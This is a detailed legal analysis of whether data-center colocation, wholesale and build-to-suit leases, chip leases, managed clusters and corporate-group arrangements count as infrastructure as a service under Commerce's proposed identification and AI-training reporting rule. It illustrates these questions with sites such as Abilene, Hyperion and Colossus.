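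A cross connect is the weakest candidate for infrastructure as a service because it is a cable and cannot run software. Cross connects make up about 86 percent of the connections that Converge Digest counts. Fabric and Fabric Cloud Router use the operator's machines, but the customer chooses what those machines connect rather than installing software on them.

Equinix's Network Edge is the best candidate for infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Equinix describes the platform as "in most ways" IaaS underneath. However, Equinix chooses how much computing power each virtual device gets and tests each device with its vendor before offering it. It is debatable whether software that the customer picks from such a list is "predefined". Even if Network Edge is IaaS, a developer could not train a large model on it, because the product is a virtual network device with computing power sized for that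 job. Having one also would not turn the developer's cage into IaaS.

The definition requires a product "with which" the customer can run software, rather than "on which". Someone could argue that colocation therefore qualifies, because a developer uses its connection to load code and data onto its chips and so, in a loose sense, runs software with the connection. But this reading also covers every internet provider. It covers electric utilities too if power is a "fundamental computing resource", because nobody can run software without electricity. The software condition would then exclude almost nothing, and Commerce would have had little reason to include it.

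Power and cooling in a colocation contract also give the customer nothing to install software on. They are fundamental to training, and a shortage of either can stop a cluster, but the customer could run the same code on the same chips in another building with a different power supply.

There is a better argument in the preamble. If Commerce does not apply the software condition strictly to content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, there seems to be little reason to apply it strictly to an operator's network services. Internet Access and Fabric both move customers' data through equipment the operator runs, much as a proxy service does.

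This argument works better against Commerce than as a reading of the definition. Commerce might treat some of an operator's network services as IaaS, but the binding text still has a software condition, and a court could conclude that the preamble's examples are wrong. Even under Commerce's looser approach, the operator's own equipment has to do some computing for the customer, so floor space, electricity, cooling and plain cables would still not count as IaaS.

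### From an empty cage to rented servers

An empty cage is the easiest case. The operator provides a locked space, power and cooling, and the customer brings every machine, so the operator is not supplying IaaS. This is true even if the customer installs ten thousand chips and uses all of them to train one model. Monitoring software does not change the classification, because the customer only reads the information it provides.

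Adding remote hands does not turn colocation into IaaS. The operator's technicians may configure and maintain the customer's servers, but that does not make the service a "managed" IaaS product, because they provide labor and not a computing resource. This is true whether a technician presses a power button or types commands on the customer's laptop. The service would be harder to classify if the operator took over the full administration of a cluster, but remote hands is much more limited than that.

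Replacement parts could change the answer. The customer still owns all of its hardware if a technician installs a new drive that the customer has bought. But if the operator lends the customer a drive from its own stock, it is supplying storage that the customer can run software from, which would arguably be a small IaaS product. The definition has no minimum size, although it would be strange to regulate an operator because of one borrowed drive.

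The first case with real doubt is colocation where the operator also supplies a network switch. A switch is a small computer that directs data between other machines, so the operator is supplying hardware and a "network" resource. The answer depends mostly on who controls the switch's software. If the operator installs and maintains it, the customer can only use a network that the operator has already defined, so the service does not meet the software condition. Commerce might ignore that, though, as it seems to have done with domain name resolution.

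If the customer can install an operating system of its choice on the switch, the switch meets the definition's literal terms, because it is a physical machine that the operator provides to one customer to run its own software. The operator would then be supplying IaaS, but the IaaS product would be the switch.

The switch matters more if it connects the customer's chips to one another, because a cluster cannot train a large model without its internal network. But the training code still runs on the customer's chips, so supplying the switch is different from supplying the cluster. This would be true even if the switch did some arithmetic on the data passing through it, because its maker would have defined that function.

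In the last case, the customer keeps its own chips in a cage and also rents servers that the operator owns. The servers are clearly IaaS if the customer can run its own software on them. This case is realistic, since Equinix sells managed platforms for cloud, storage and backup alongside its cages and expects long-term growth for companies that can bundle colocation with outsourced computing. Not every managed platform lets customers run their own software, so each product needs its own analysis.

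### Whether renting servers brings in the whole contract

If a foreign developer kept ten thousand of its own chips in a colocation cage and rented two servers from the operator, the customer identification program would apply only to the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security limits the program to accounts for IaaS products, and the cage is not an IaaS product.

Putting the cage and the servers in a single contract should not change this. The operator could argue, probably correctly, that only part of the contract covers IaaS. Otherwise the rule's scope would depend on how many documents the parties signed.

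Because of the two servers, the operator would still have to collect the developer's name, address and payment details, and the names of its beneficial owners. The same developer owns the chips in the cage, so the operator would learn who was behind the whole site. But its power to act on that information under the proposed rule would be narrower. If it could not verify the developer's identity, its program might require it to close the account, which would mean taking back the two servers, but the rule would not require it to empty the cage. Special measures have the same limit, because they restrict opening or keeping an account.

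The duty to report AI training might go further. Section 7.308 requires "each U.S. IaaS provider" to report any covered transaction it knows about. A "transaction" is any transfer of value, including payment for a good or service, and is "covered" if it involves a foreign person and could result in the training of a qualifying model. Neither definition requires the transaction to involve an account or an IaaS product.

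On a literal reading, the operator might have to report training on the ten thousand chips it does not own. Renting out the two servers makes it an IaaS provider, and leasing the cage to a foreign developer is a transfer of value that could result in training. An exemption from the identification program would not remove any such duty, because the exemptions do not extend to § 7.308. The operator would have to report only if it had "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability that training will take place.

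Commerce probably did not intend this. The wording suggests that it was thinking of training on rented computers. The heading of the regulations refers to the use of providers' "products" for AI training, and the preamble describes failing to report a "covered IaaS transaction" as a violation. The report must include payment details for "the account" and the internet addresses that the customer uses to access or manage it.

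Under the literal reading, two operators could lease identical cages to foreign developers, and only the one that also rented out a few servers would have to report. That operator could probably avoid the duty by moving its server rentals to a separate company, as long as the company leasing the cages offered no other IaaS. Commerce is unlikely to have chosen such an arbitrary way to get reports about customer-owned chips. The narrower reading is therefore better, although adding "IaaS" before "transaction" in § 7.308 would have removed the doubt.

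The literal reading would matter much more if Commerce also treated network services as IaaS. Any American operator that sold managed internet access could then be an IaaS provider, and might have to report AI training by foreign customers in its cages even if it had never rented out a server. This is the most plausible way for the proposed rule to reach ordinary colocation, but Commerce would have to win two doubtful arguments, about the software condition and the meaning of "transaction".

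## Wholesale leases, powered shells and build-to-suit campuses

A developer that needs hundreds of megawatts soon outgrows a cage in a shared building and leases a whole hall, building or campus. The operator then becomes a landlord in the everyday sense. It may have only one tenant on the site and sell it only space, power and cooling.

### How the leases work

Hyperscale leases, which are leases to the largest tenants, usually run for at least ten years, according to Bisnow, a real estate news outlet. Landlords borrow heavily to build for a single tenant, so their lenders want a long commitment from a company that can pay. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for a project in Abilene, Texas, that was already fully leased to a long-term tenant, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), a law firm that worked on the deal.

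Rent depends mainly on how much power capacity the tenant leases. In the last quarter of 2025, Digital Realty, a large data-center landlord, signed leases for more than one megawatt at an average of $181 per kilowatt per month. Customers taking less than a megawatt paid $282. At the lower rate, a tenant with 100 megawatts would pay about $217 million a year. The tenant is paying for capacity rather than computing, so the landlord doesn't need to know whether the chips are training a model or sitting idle.

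Digital Realty puts its powered shells in a small category with storage and office space, for which it gives only a price per square foot. That measure makes sense for a shell because the tenant has to build much of the electrical system needed to deliver usable power.

Tenants usually pay for electricity separately from rent. Digital Core REIT's *Customer Situation Overview* (2023), a landlord's filing about one of its customers, covers five single-tenant shells and a small part of a shared building in Frankfurt. About 97 percent of the customer's rent came from "triple net" leases, under which a tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent, and normally utilities too. The other 3 percent came from a contract in which the landlord covers the building's running costs but charges separately for electricity. Frankfurt accounted for the same share of the rent, so the shells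 were presumably all triple net.

The tenant of a shell fits out the halls itself. A wholesale landlord hands over finished halls, and a build-to-suit landlord finishes them to the tenant's specification. Either the landlord or the tenant may then run the transformers, generators, pumps and chillers. edgar.tools' *Digital Realty Trust, Inc* lists "Critical Facilities Management" among the company's products, and the name suggests that tenants can pay the landlord to do this work. The developer of the Abilene buildings also operates them, while the tenant will manage the property at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

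Commercial leases usually let the landlord enter, with notice, to inspect the building and make repairs. That right covers the roof and the wiring but not the tenant's accounts or files. The full leases for the sites discussed below do not appear to be public, so their landlords may have negotiated broader access. But a landlord walking through the hall would see racks of running machines and could not tell what they were computing.

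### Applying the four questions

A powered shell is the easiest case to classify. The landlord leases a building with a power connection and routes for fiber to a separate customer, but supplies no computing hardware. The tenant brings in its own machines, runs its software on them and controls everything inside the walls.

A wholesale landlord supplies more equipment, and some of it contains computers. Modern chillers and switchgear have electronic controllers, and a building-management system monitors them. These computers run the landlord's software to operate the building. The tenant cannot install its own programs on them, so the answer to the second question is no, even if they count as computing hardware.

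Build-to-suit looks closest to supplying a cluster, because the landlord may design the whole building around one. Data Center Dynamics reported that the Abilene design, for example, allows for direct-to-chip liquid cooling, which carries coolant to plates mounted on the processors. The building's plumbing then ends a few millimeters from the chips, but it only removes heat. The tenant supplies the processors and runs its code on them, so the landlord does not provide the cluster even when it designs the building for one.

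All three forms therefore fall outside the definition because, as with colocation, the landlord supplies no computing resource. The case for excluding them is stronger than the case for excluding colocation, mainly because there are fewer counterarguments. The best arguments for including colocation rely on the operator's network services and on the switches, spare parts and rented servers it may supply along with a cage. A landlord with one tenant in a building has no other customers there to connect that tenant to, and may have few or no staff near the machines.

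The tenant of a whole building also has more control than a colocation customer, because it decides who enters the halls and how to arrange them. A colocation customer shares corridors and cooling with other customers under the operator's rules, and the operator can order it to remove unsafe equipment. All the evidence on the third question therefore points to the tenant.

### What could weaken the landlord's case

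A landlord that bought the chips and let the tenant load its own software on them would be selling IaaS, even if the contract was titled "lease". The arrangement is harder to classify if the tenant owns the chips and the landlord's staff administer them, since the landlord is then providing labor on someone else's machines. Operating the plant does not raise this problem, because a technician can keep the chillers running without logging in to a server.

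The owners of a large campus may pay for its network as well as its buildings, which could weaken the argument that they don't provide infrastructure as a service. Ducts and fiber don't weaken that argument, but switches that join the chips into a cluster would raise the same doubts as they do in colocation.

A similar question has been hard to settle in tax law. A real estate investment trust (REIT) is a property company that gets favorable tax treatment as long as most of its income comes from real estate. A REIT that adds cloud services to its leases needs to know whether it is still collecting rent or has started selling a service. FTI Consulting's *Call for REIT Guidance* criticized the Treasury's proposed rules on cloud transactions, as they stood in 2024, for treating each transaction as entirely a lease or entirely a service, with a heavy bias toward services. FTI thought the rules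 gave too little weight to who has economic possession of the property, where the property is, and whether the services are incidental to a tenancy.

A tax rule would not bind Commerce, but FTI's factors are sensible evidence for the third question, about control, and in an ordinary wholesale lease they favor the landlord. The comparison also shows an advantage of Commerce's approach of classifying each product separately, under which a few rented servers do not turn a whole building into IaaS.

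That advantage would shrink if Commerce read the reporting duty in § 7.308 literally, without limiting it to IaaS transactions. The risk is realistic for a landlord like Crusoe, which builds and operates the Abilene data center and, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), also runs a cloud platform that rents out Nvidia GPUs. If Crusoe leased a building directly to a foreign developer, it might have to report the developer's training because of its separate cloud business.

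### Who would owe the duties

Leaving landlords out does not always leave a gap. It depends on whether another company sells computing to the developer.

| Who stands between the building and the model | Who owns the building | Who supplies the chips | Who would owe duties if the developer were foreign | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cloud company | A landlord | The cloud company | The cloud company | Abilene |
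| Nobody; the developer is the tenant | A landlord | The developer | Nobody | Hyperion |
| Nobody; the developer is the owner | The developer | The developer | Nobody | xAI's own training at Colossus II |

The developers at all three sites are American, so the duties would not apply to them even if the rule were in force. The sites still show how the same arrangements would work for a foreign company.

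### Abilene: a cloud company in the middle

Crusoe (2024) announced the first phase of the Abilene campus as a build-to-suit project in a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. According to Persall's *Crusoe Energy Systems, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure*, funds run by the two investment firms would sponsor a data center of 206 megawatts and 998,000 square feet, and Crusoe would design, build and operate it. A second phase added six buildings to the first two, for a total of 1.2 gigawatts, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe.

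The joint venture's partners did not name the tenant, but Data Center Dynamics noted earlier reports that it was Oracle. Later accounts support this. Sacra, an investment research firm, says the campus runs on Oracle's cloud under a 15-year lease and that Oracle delivered the first racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025. Sacra also treats Crusoe's work there as part of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-center project, which makes OpenAI the developer that ultimately uses the campus's computing capacity. These accounts describe the project as it stood in 2024 and 2025, and the terms may have changed since.

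On those facts, Oracle is an IaaS provider because it supplies the chips and OpenAI can run its own software on them. Oracle would still be one if it leased the chips from someone else. If OpenAI were foreign, Oracle would have to verify its identity and that of any foreign beneficial owners, and report any training run that met Commerce's technical conditions.

The funds and Crusoe would have no duties as landlord and building operator. Exempting them would sacrifice little information, because Oracle has a direct contract with the developer and maintains the machines, so it should know more about the training than a company that only cools them. A second report from the landlord would mostly repeat Oracle's or show only that a large American cloud company was using a lot of electricity.

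The arrangement works less well if the company in the middle is a foreign cloud company, which might not count as an American provider even if its chips are in a leased data hall in the United States. The landlord could then be the only company in the chain that is certainly American, and it would have no duties.

### Hyperion: the developer as tenant

Meta develops its own AI models and will be the only tenant of Hyperion, a campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the project's joint venture and Meta owns 20 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). The partners committed to pay their shares of about $27 billion for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. These costs don't appear to include chips, so Meta will presumably supply them.

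Meta has agreed to lease every facility on the campus once construction is complete. The leases have an initial term of only four years, with options to extend. To make the short term acceptable to investors, Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it must pay the joint venture a capped amount based on the campus's value at the time. Meta can therefore leave much earlier than an ordinary hyperscale tenant, but it keeps some of the risk that nobody else will want the buildings.

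The short lease term and the guarantee do not affect the classification. The definition sets no minimum or maximum term, and guaranteeing a building's value does not provide processing. Meta's 20 percent stake also matters little. The joint venture is a separate company from its tenant, so it has a distinct customer, but that customer is getting buildings and plant.

If Meta were foreign, nobody would owe the duties. The joint venture would be a landlord, and Meta would be training on its own chips. The chip manufacturer would have sold equipment rather than provided a service, and the electric utility would be even further from the definition. A foreign developer could lease an American campus like this and train a covered model without any company having to identify it to Commerce under the proposed rule. Bisnow reports that Hyperion will initially support two gigawatts of AI computing,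 so a single lease can cover a very large amount of computing.

Hyperion also shows why a duty on the landlord might produce little information. Meta, the tenant, is to provide construction and property management, so it will run the landlord's building. The investors would know Meta's identity, rent and lease terms, but they would probably have to ask Meta to learn anything about the training. Landlords could easily follow a rule that only required them to identify their tenants, but they would need the tenant's cooperation to report training runs.

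### Colossus: the developer as owner

The Colossus data centers around Memphis belong to the AI business that Elon Musk founded as xAI. SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its public share offering, and some sources now call the business SpaceXAI. The sites illustrate ownership well because xAI began as a tenant at one of them.

CoStar's *Home to One of the World's Largest Supercomputers* reports that Phoenix Investors, a real estate company, bought a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis in late 2023 and had leased it to xAI by March 2024. xAI filled the building with chips and began operating it as a data center, Colossus I, in June 2024. For almost two years, Colossus I was structured like Hyperion, with a landlord owning the building, xAI owning the chips, and nobody selling computing to xAI.

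In May 2026, Phoenix Investors (2026) announced that it had sold the 785,000-square-foot building and 217 acres to a SpaceX subsidiary for $185 million. CoStar reports that public records confirm the purchase. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the data center's capital cost at $12.9 billion, so the property's price was about 1.4 percent of that. The sale gave the developer ownership of the building it had been leasing, but it did not change anyone's duties under the proposed rule. Phoenix had none before the sale, and selling the building did not make anyone an IaaS provider.

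xAI took a more direct route at Colossus II. A company affiliated with it bought several parcels on Tulane Road in Memphis for almost $80 million, as WREG, a local television station, reported from property records. xAI later bought an adjoining building across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025). These purchases do not establish who owns every part of the complex, but they put xAI or its affiliates in possession of the main buildings, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips.

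When a developer trains its own model there, the answer to the fourth question determines whether the training counts as IaaS. In May 2026, SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5, the next version of its own AI model, at Colossus II (quoted in Willison 2026). That work had no separate customer, so it was not IaaS. If xAI were foreign, nobody would have to verify its identity or report the training, just as at Hyperion. Adding landlords to the definition would not change this, because Colossus II has no landlord.

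But the Colossus sites no longer serve only their owner. The same passage describes "Cloud Services Agreements" that give Anthropic, another American AI developer, access to computing capacity at both sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees at the start, and either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has taken all of Colossus I. Google has a similar deal with SpaceX, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). These agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

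SpaceX is almost certainly an IaaS provider under those agreements. It supplies the chips, and a developer would be unlikely to pay that much for them unless it could run its own software. If Anthropic were foreign, SpaceX would have to verify its identity and report any covered training it knew about. The length of the contract would not help SpaceX argue that it was a landlord, because contracts for computers and leases of buildings can run for similar periods. SpaceX's agreement to provide Anthropic with computers runs for about three years, and Meta's initial lease of buildings at Hyperion runs for four.

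The proposed rule would therefore give SpaceX customer identification duties for the Colossus II capacity it rents out but none for the capacity it uses itself, even if both are in the same hall. SpaceX could also change which capacity the duties cover, without changing the hardware, by buying a customer and making it a subsidiary. Epoch AI lists Cursor, a coding tool, as another user of the site, and SpaceX agreed in 2026 to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion.

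The proposed rule does not explain how to treat computing that one company in a group supplies to another. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so it could be a customer if it had a contract for the service. But capacity that a group keeps for itself is not obviously "offered to a consumer". This uncertainty matters little when both companies are American, but it would matter more if a foreign developer placed its chips with an American subsidiary and trained on them from abroad. The subsidiary would have to identify and report its parent if the arrangement counted as IaaS.

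## Leased chips, managed clusters and other cases on the boundary

In the cases so far, the company that owned the chips usually also ran them. AI developers now often separate ownership from operation, mostly because investors will pay for chips that a developer cannot afford to buy outright. One company may then own the chips, another may own the building that houses them, and a third may employ the technicians who keep them running.

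### Chips that an investor owns and the user keeps

A chip lessor buys servers and leases them to a user, which may install and run them in its own building. The lessor can be an investment fund with no technicians or data center.

xAI has used this arrangement on a large scale. In October 2025, Verdict described a plan in which a special-purpose company (one created for a single deal) would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus II and lease them to xAI for five years. Lenders would have a claim on the chips rather than on xAI's other assets. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again*, the special-purpose company would pay only for chips, and xAI already owned the land. Longport adds that xAI would have an option to buy the chips when the lease ended.

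Later documents confirm most of this. SpaceX told investors that a subsidiary of xAI had signed three leases for computing equipment with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm. The subsidiary must pay about $20.2 billion over the lives of the leases, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* describes a Valor fund that bought equipment for $5.4 billion and leases it to an xAI subsidiary on triple net terms. SpaceX's account of its dealings with Valor doesn't include the five-year term or the option to buy, so the sources for both are press reports.

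There is a good argument that a chip lease is IaaS under the text of the proposed rule. Servers provide processing, the user can install any software on them, and the lessor and the user are separate companies. The definition covers a "product or service", so the lessor may not have to do more than hand over the machines. A lease can qualify even if the user controls the hardware, because the sentence about control describes only the usual case, in which the user does not. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security also refers to "servers offered for rent or lease".

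This reading also seems to cover sales. A server sold by a manufacturer is a product on which the buyer can run its own software, but Commerce presumably did not mean to regulate every company that sells computers. The definition must have some limit, most likely in the term itself. Courts sometimes read a definition in light of the ordinary meaning of the words it defines, and "as a service" suggests that the provider keeps doing something for the customer after delivery.

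The proposal contains some support for that limit. Its preamble describes IaaS customers as avoiding the direct cost of maintaining and operating servers, but under a triple net lease the user pays those costs. Even an "unmanaged" provider has to keep its product available, whereas a fund that has shipped its servers to someone else's building may have nothing further to do. The recordkeeping requirements also fit badly, because a provider must collect the internet addresses from which a customer uses or administers its account, and a user who keeps the servers can log in to them without using the lessor's systems.

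Someone arguing for inclusion could reply that a lease differs from a sale even without a maintenance condition. A seller gives up the machine permanently, while a lessor keeps providing it, in the sense that the user may run it only during the lease and the lessor can then lease it to someone else. This reading excludes computer shops from the rule without adding anything to the text. It is slightly better for an ordinary lease, where the lessor takes the chips back while they still have value, but a court could easily disagree.

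The answer matters a lot if the user is foreign. If xAI had been a foreign company training its own model, the Valor fund might have been the only American company supplying it with computing hardware. The fund could easily have identified its customer, because investors study a company's finances before committing billions of dollars to it.

A chip lessor may also know more about the training than a landlord does. Apollo, the investment firm that led the financing, announced that the equipment would support "ongoing model training and development of Grok". A lessor in that deal could hardly deny expecting a training run, given how broadly the proposed rule defines knowledge. It would still need the user's help to report any details.

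Including chip lessors would extend the duties beyond the United States. A product counts as American if its owner is American, so an American fund that leased chips to a developer in Malaysia would have to identify the developer. Export controls already apply to shipping advanced chips abroad, and some of the information would probably duplicate what the exporter has to find out anyway.

More developers may soon keep leased chips in their own buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* mentions five-year equipment leases for TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's AI chips). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the same filing that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers. If it put leased TPUs in them, its position would be much like xAI's at Colossus II.

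### Sale and leaseback

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor for cash and immediately leases it back. The chips don't have to move, and the same staff can keep running the same jobs.

SpaceX recorded the Valor leases as failed sale-leasebacks, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*. Such a deal counts as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the equipment. Roytburg writes that xAI's subsidiary sold the chips to Valor and leased them back but kept effective control, so SpaceX treats Valor as a lender and the chips as collateral in its accounts. About $9 billion appears on SpaceX's balance sheet as debt. *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion of the company's filing, quotes the filing's phrase "recorded as failed sale-leaseback transactions". Roytburg also writes that SpaceX's auditor insisted on this treatment,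 but that seems to be an inference from the filing.

The earlier reports described the special-purpose company buying new chips and did not mention a sale by xAI. Both versions could be right, because accounting rules can treat a lease as a sale and leaseback if the user controlled the equipment before the lease began, even when the investor's money went to the manufacturer.

Valor and xAI are distinct companies, so the lease has a separate customer, even though Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board. It is less clear whether Valor provides any processing. If xAI already controlled the chips, the deal gave it money but no additional computing. A bank that made a loan secured by a cluster's chips would not be an IaaS provider, and a leaseback that works like a loan should be treated the same way.

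The sums are consistent with a loan. The smallest of the three leases requires payments of $6.59 billion. If the $5.4 billion purchase belongs to that lease, the rent would exceed the price by about 22 percent, so Valor would not need another user to recover its money. The rent would exceed the price by more under either of the other two leases.

But the accounting treatment does not determine who holds legal title. If Valor legally owns the chips, xAI is using another company's processors under a contract, and the proposed rule's text does not mention accounting. Commerce might also worry that a lessor could avoid the rule by adding an option to buy. The better view is still that a lender provides no computing, though each contract's terms would need to be checked. If a sale and leaseback does give the investor control of the chips, and the investor expects them back, it is an ordinary chip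 lease.

### Contractors who run the customer's cluster

A developer can also own its chips and pay a contractor to install and administer them. The contractor sets up the network, creates accounts, schedules jobs and replaces failed parts. This is far more than remote hands, because the contractor's staff log in to the machines and decide how the machines work together.

A contractor that works only on the customer's machines supplies labor, not computing resources, even though it looks like the provider of a "managed" product. A remote-hands technician does the same. If administration alone were enough to count as IaaS, an outside IT support firm that looks after the servers in a client's office would be an IaaS provider.

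The preamble's sentence about consumers who contract with a third party for access to hardware supports the opposite conclusion. Read literally, it covers a developer that hands its whole cluster to a contractor, since the developer may not manage the hardware day to day and its researchers may reach their own chips only through the contractor's login system.

The contractor's management of the cluster probably should not decide the case. The developer can dismiss the contractor and keep the cluster, which is a stronger form of control than managing it. The sentence also refers to a third party providing access, and a contractor cannot really provide an owner with access to its own property. But if the contractor also supplies some of the machines, such as storage servers or the computers that assign jobs, and lets the developer run its own software on them, it is selling IaaS, at least for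 those machines.

Anthropic's arrangement with Fluidstack, a company that deploys and operates AI clusters, resembles a managed, customer-owned cluster, except that Anthropic leases the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Fluidstack leases the data centers from their owners, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for data-center capacity and for deploying and operating the equipment.

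| Company | Role | IaaS provider to Anthropic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TeraWulf and other property developers | Build and own the data centers through project companies | No |
| Fluidstack | Leases the data centers and sells Anthropic capacity, deployment and operation | Only if it also supplies computing hardware |
| AI XPV Platform | Owns the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic | Uncertain, like other chip lessors |
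| Broadcom | Covers part of the lessor's losses if Anthropic stops paying | No |
| Google | Covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent | No |

Whether Fluidstack provides IaaS depends on details that remain unclear. Lockwood writes in his notes that it deploys and operates the accelerators, networks and storage, but he adds a question mark. Even if he is right, Fluidstack could operate the storage without owning it. The Information reports that Google used Fluidstack to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic, which is as consistent with supplying labor and buildings as with supplying hardware. Fluidstack is also a partner in joint ventures at two of the five sites that Epoch AI lists, but part-owning a building does not make it an IaaS provider.

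Much like a cloud customer, Anthropic gets chips in a powered hall and another company's staff to keep them running. A single company that sold all this would plainly be an IaaS provider. When two companies each sell part of it, the lessor can argue that it supplies no service, and the contractor can argue that it supplies no hardware.

AI XPV Platform, the lessor, has a weaker argument than Fluidstack for falling outside the definition, because its contract, not Fluidstack's, gives Anthropic the use of processors, and the definition covers products as well as services. If either company has duties, it should therefore be the lessor, although Fluidstack would be much better placed to report a training run. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease, and it would probably become a provider if it then rented the racks to another developer.

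### A whole cluster for one customer

Anthropic's contract for Colossus I gives it more than 300 megawatts of capacity and roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). Anthropic has the whole cluster to itself and has agreed to pay for it for years. This looks much like leasing a building, and a provider in SpaceX's position might say it had simply rented out its property with the machines inside.

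That argument is hard to make under the definition, which expressly includes bare metal and doesn't limit the number of machines or the length of the contract. Calling the contract a lease would not help either, because the preamble refers to leasing servers as well as renting them.

The objections to covering a chip lessor also do not apply here, because the machines stay in SpaceX's data center and SpaceX has to keep them available. If SpaceX fails to do so, Anthropic can send in its own technicians only if the contract allows it.

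The length and size of a deal have little bearing on whether it is IaaS. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, discusses Anthropic's SpaceX agreement alongside its twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky. The Kentucky campus involves more power than Colossus I, and the lease is a much longer commitment than the SpaceX agreement. But only the SpaceX agreement is IaaS, because SpaceX supplies chips and TeraWulf does not.

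SpaceX would be a provider even for chips that belong to Valor because, like a reseller, it does not need to own the machines. Some of the capacity it rents out is at Colossus II, the site for which xAI planned to lease chips, so a customer's work may be running on leased machines. If Valor were also a provider, it would have to identify the xAI subsidiary as its customer, and SpaceX would have to identify the developer using the chips.

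The classification becomes less certain as the provider does less. Suppose SpaceX stopped maintaining the servers and gave Anthropic control of the hall, keeping only ownership. The contract would then combine a chip lease and a building lease. It would probably still be IaaS, because SpaceX would still be supplying the processors, but SpaceX could make every argument against that classification that a chip lessor can.

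### Joint ventures and affiliates

The remaining doubtful cases depend on whether the company using the chips is distinct from the company supplying them. The proposed rule defines an entity to include a joint venture, a corporation, a "group" and a "subgroup".

A joint venture is a separate entity from its partners. If an American company and a foreign developer set up a venture in Delaware to own chips, and the venture rents them to the developer, the developer is a foreign customer even though it owns part of the venture.

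The result is different if the venture trains the model itself. The venture is an American company using its own chips, so there is no customer and no IaaS. The foreign partner could receive a copy of the model without opening an account. The proposed rule defines "transaction" to include an investment, so the partner's contribution might count as a transaction that could result in training. But the venture would have to report the investment only if it also sold IaaS to someone and § 7.308 were read literally.

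Supply within a corporate group is harder to classify. xAI may be an example, since one subsidiary, which Roytburg calls CTC, holds the equipment leases, and other companies in the group presumably use the chips to develop Grok. If the parent were foreign and CTC American, CTC would be giving a foreign company the use of a very large cluster and would know what the cluster was for.

The argument for treating this arrangement as IaaS is that the subsidiary is a separate legal entity. Large groups often write contracts between their own companies for tax reasons. The word "subgroup" suggests that Commerce wanted to cover parts of larger organizations. If the arrangement did not count as IaaS, a foreign parent could avoid identification by forming an American subsidiary to hold its chips, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

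The argument against treating a subsidiary that holds its parent's chips as a provider rests on the word "offered". Such a subsidiary has nothing to offer anyone else, and the parent decides whether the supply continues. The word "group" may also support this argument, because a whole corporate group could count as one entity, and an entity cannot be its own customer. Identifying the parent would often be a formality, since a subsidiary knows who owns it. But Commerce would learn of the parent's model training only if someone had to report it.

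A written contract with a price and a bill would probably make the parent company a customer, because they show the "formal business relationship" that an account requires. Without a contract, the corporate group is just allocating its own equipment. Two departments of one company are an easier case, since a company cannot contract with itself.

### How accounting and tax law treat the same contract

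Accountants and tax authorities were separating leases from services long before Commerce began regulating IaaS. We can apply their tests to a single contract and compare the results with those under the proposed rule.

Suppose a developer rents 1,250 numbered servers, each with eight AI chips, for three years at a fixed monthly fee. The servers fill one hall in the provider's data center. The developer reaches them over a network, has sole use of them and decides which jobs they run. The provider supplies power, keeps the servers working and may replace only those that fail.

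Under ASC 842, the American accounting standard for leases, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time. The servers are identified because the contract lists them and the provider may swap them only for repairs. The developer controls their use because it gets nearly all the benefit from them and directs what they do. The developer would therefore record a lease of the servers and a separate service for power and maintenance.

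The tax rules on cloud transactions, in Treas. Reg. § 1.861-19, mainly determine whether income is from the United States or abroad. They cover on-demand network access to computer hardware, among other things. The draft rules gave no example of cloud infrastructure that counted as a lease, as FTI Consulting complained. The final version, issued in January 2025, treats all cloud transactions as services. The provider in the example is therefore selling a service unless it can show that a fixed three-year reservation is not "on-demand", which would be difficult because the developer can use the servers whenever it likes.

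So the contract is a lease for accounting purposes and a service for tax purposes. Under the proposed rule it is IaaS either way, since the definition covers both products and services. Changing one contract term at a time shows where the three classifications differ.

| Version of the contract | Lease accounting | Cloud tax rules | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | Lease of the servers, plus services | Service | IaaS |
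| The provider may move the developer's work to other servers whenever it can and it profits from doing so | Service | Service | IaaS |
| The developer keeps the servers in its own building and runs them | Lease of the servers | Outside the cloud rules; probably a lease | Uncertain |
| The developer owns the servers and rents the hall | Lease of the hall | Outside the cloud rules | Not IaaS |

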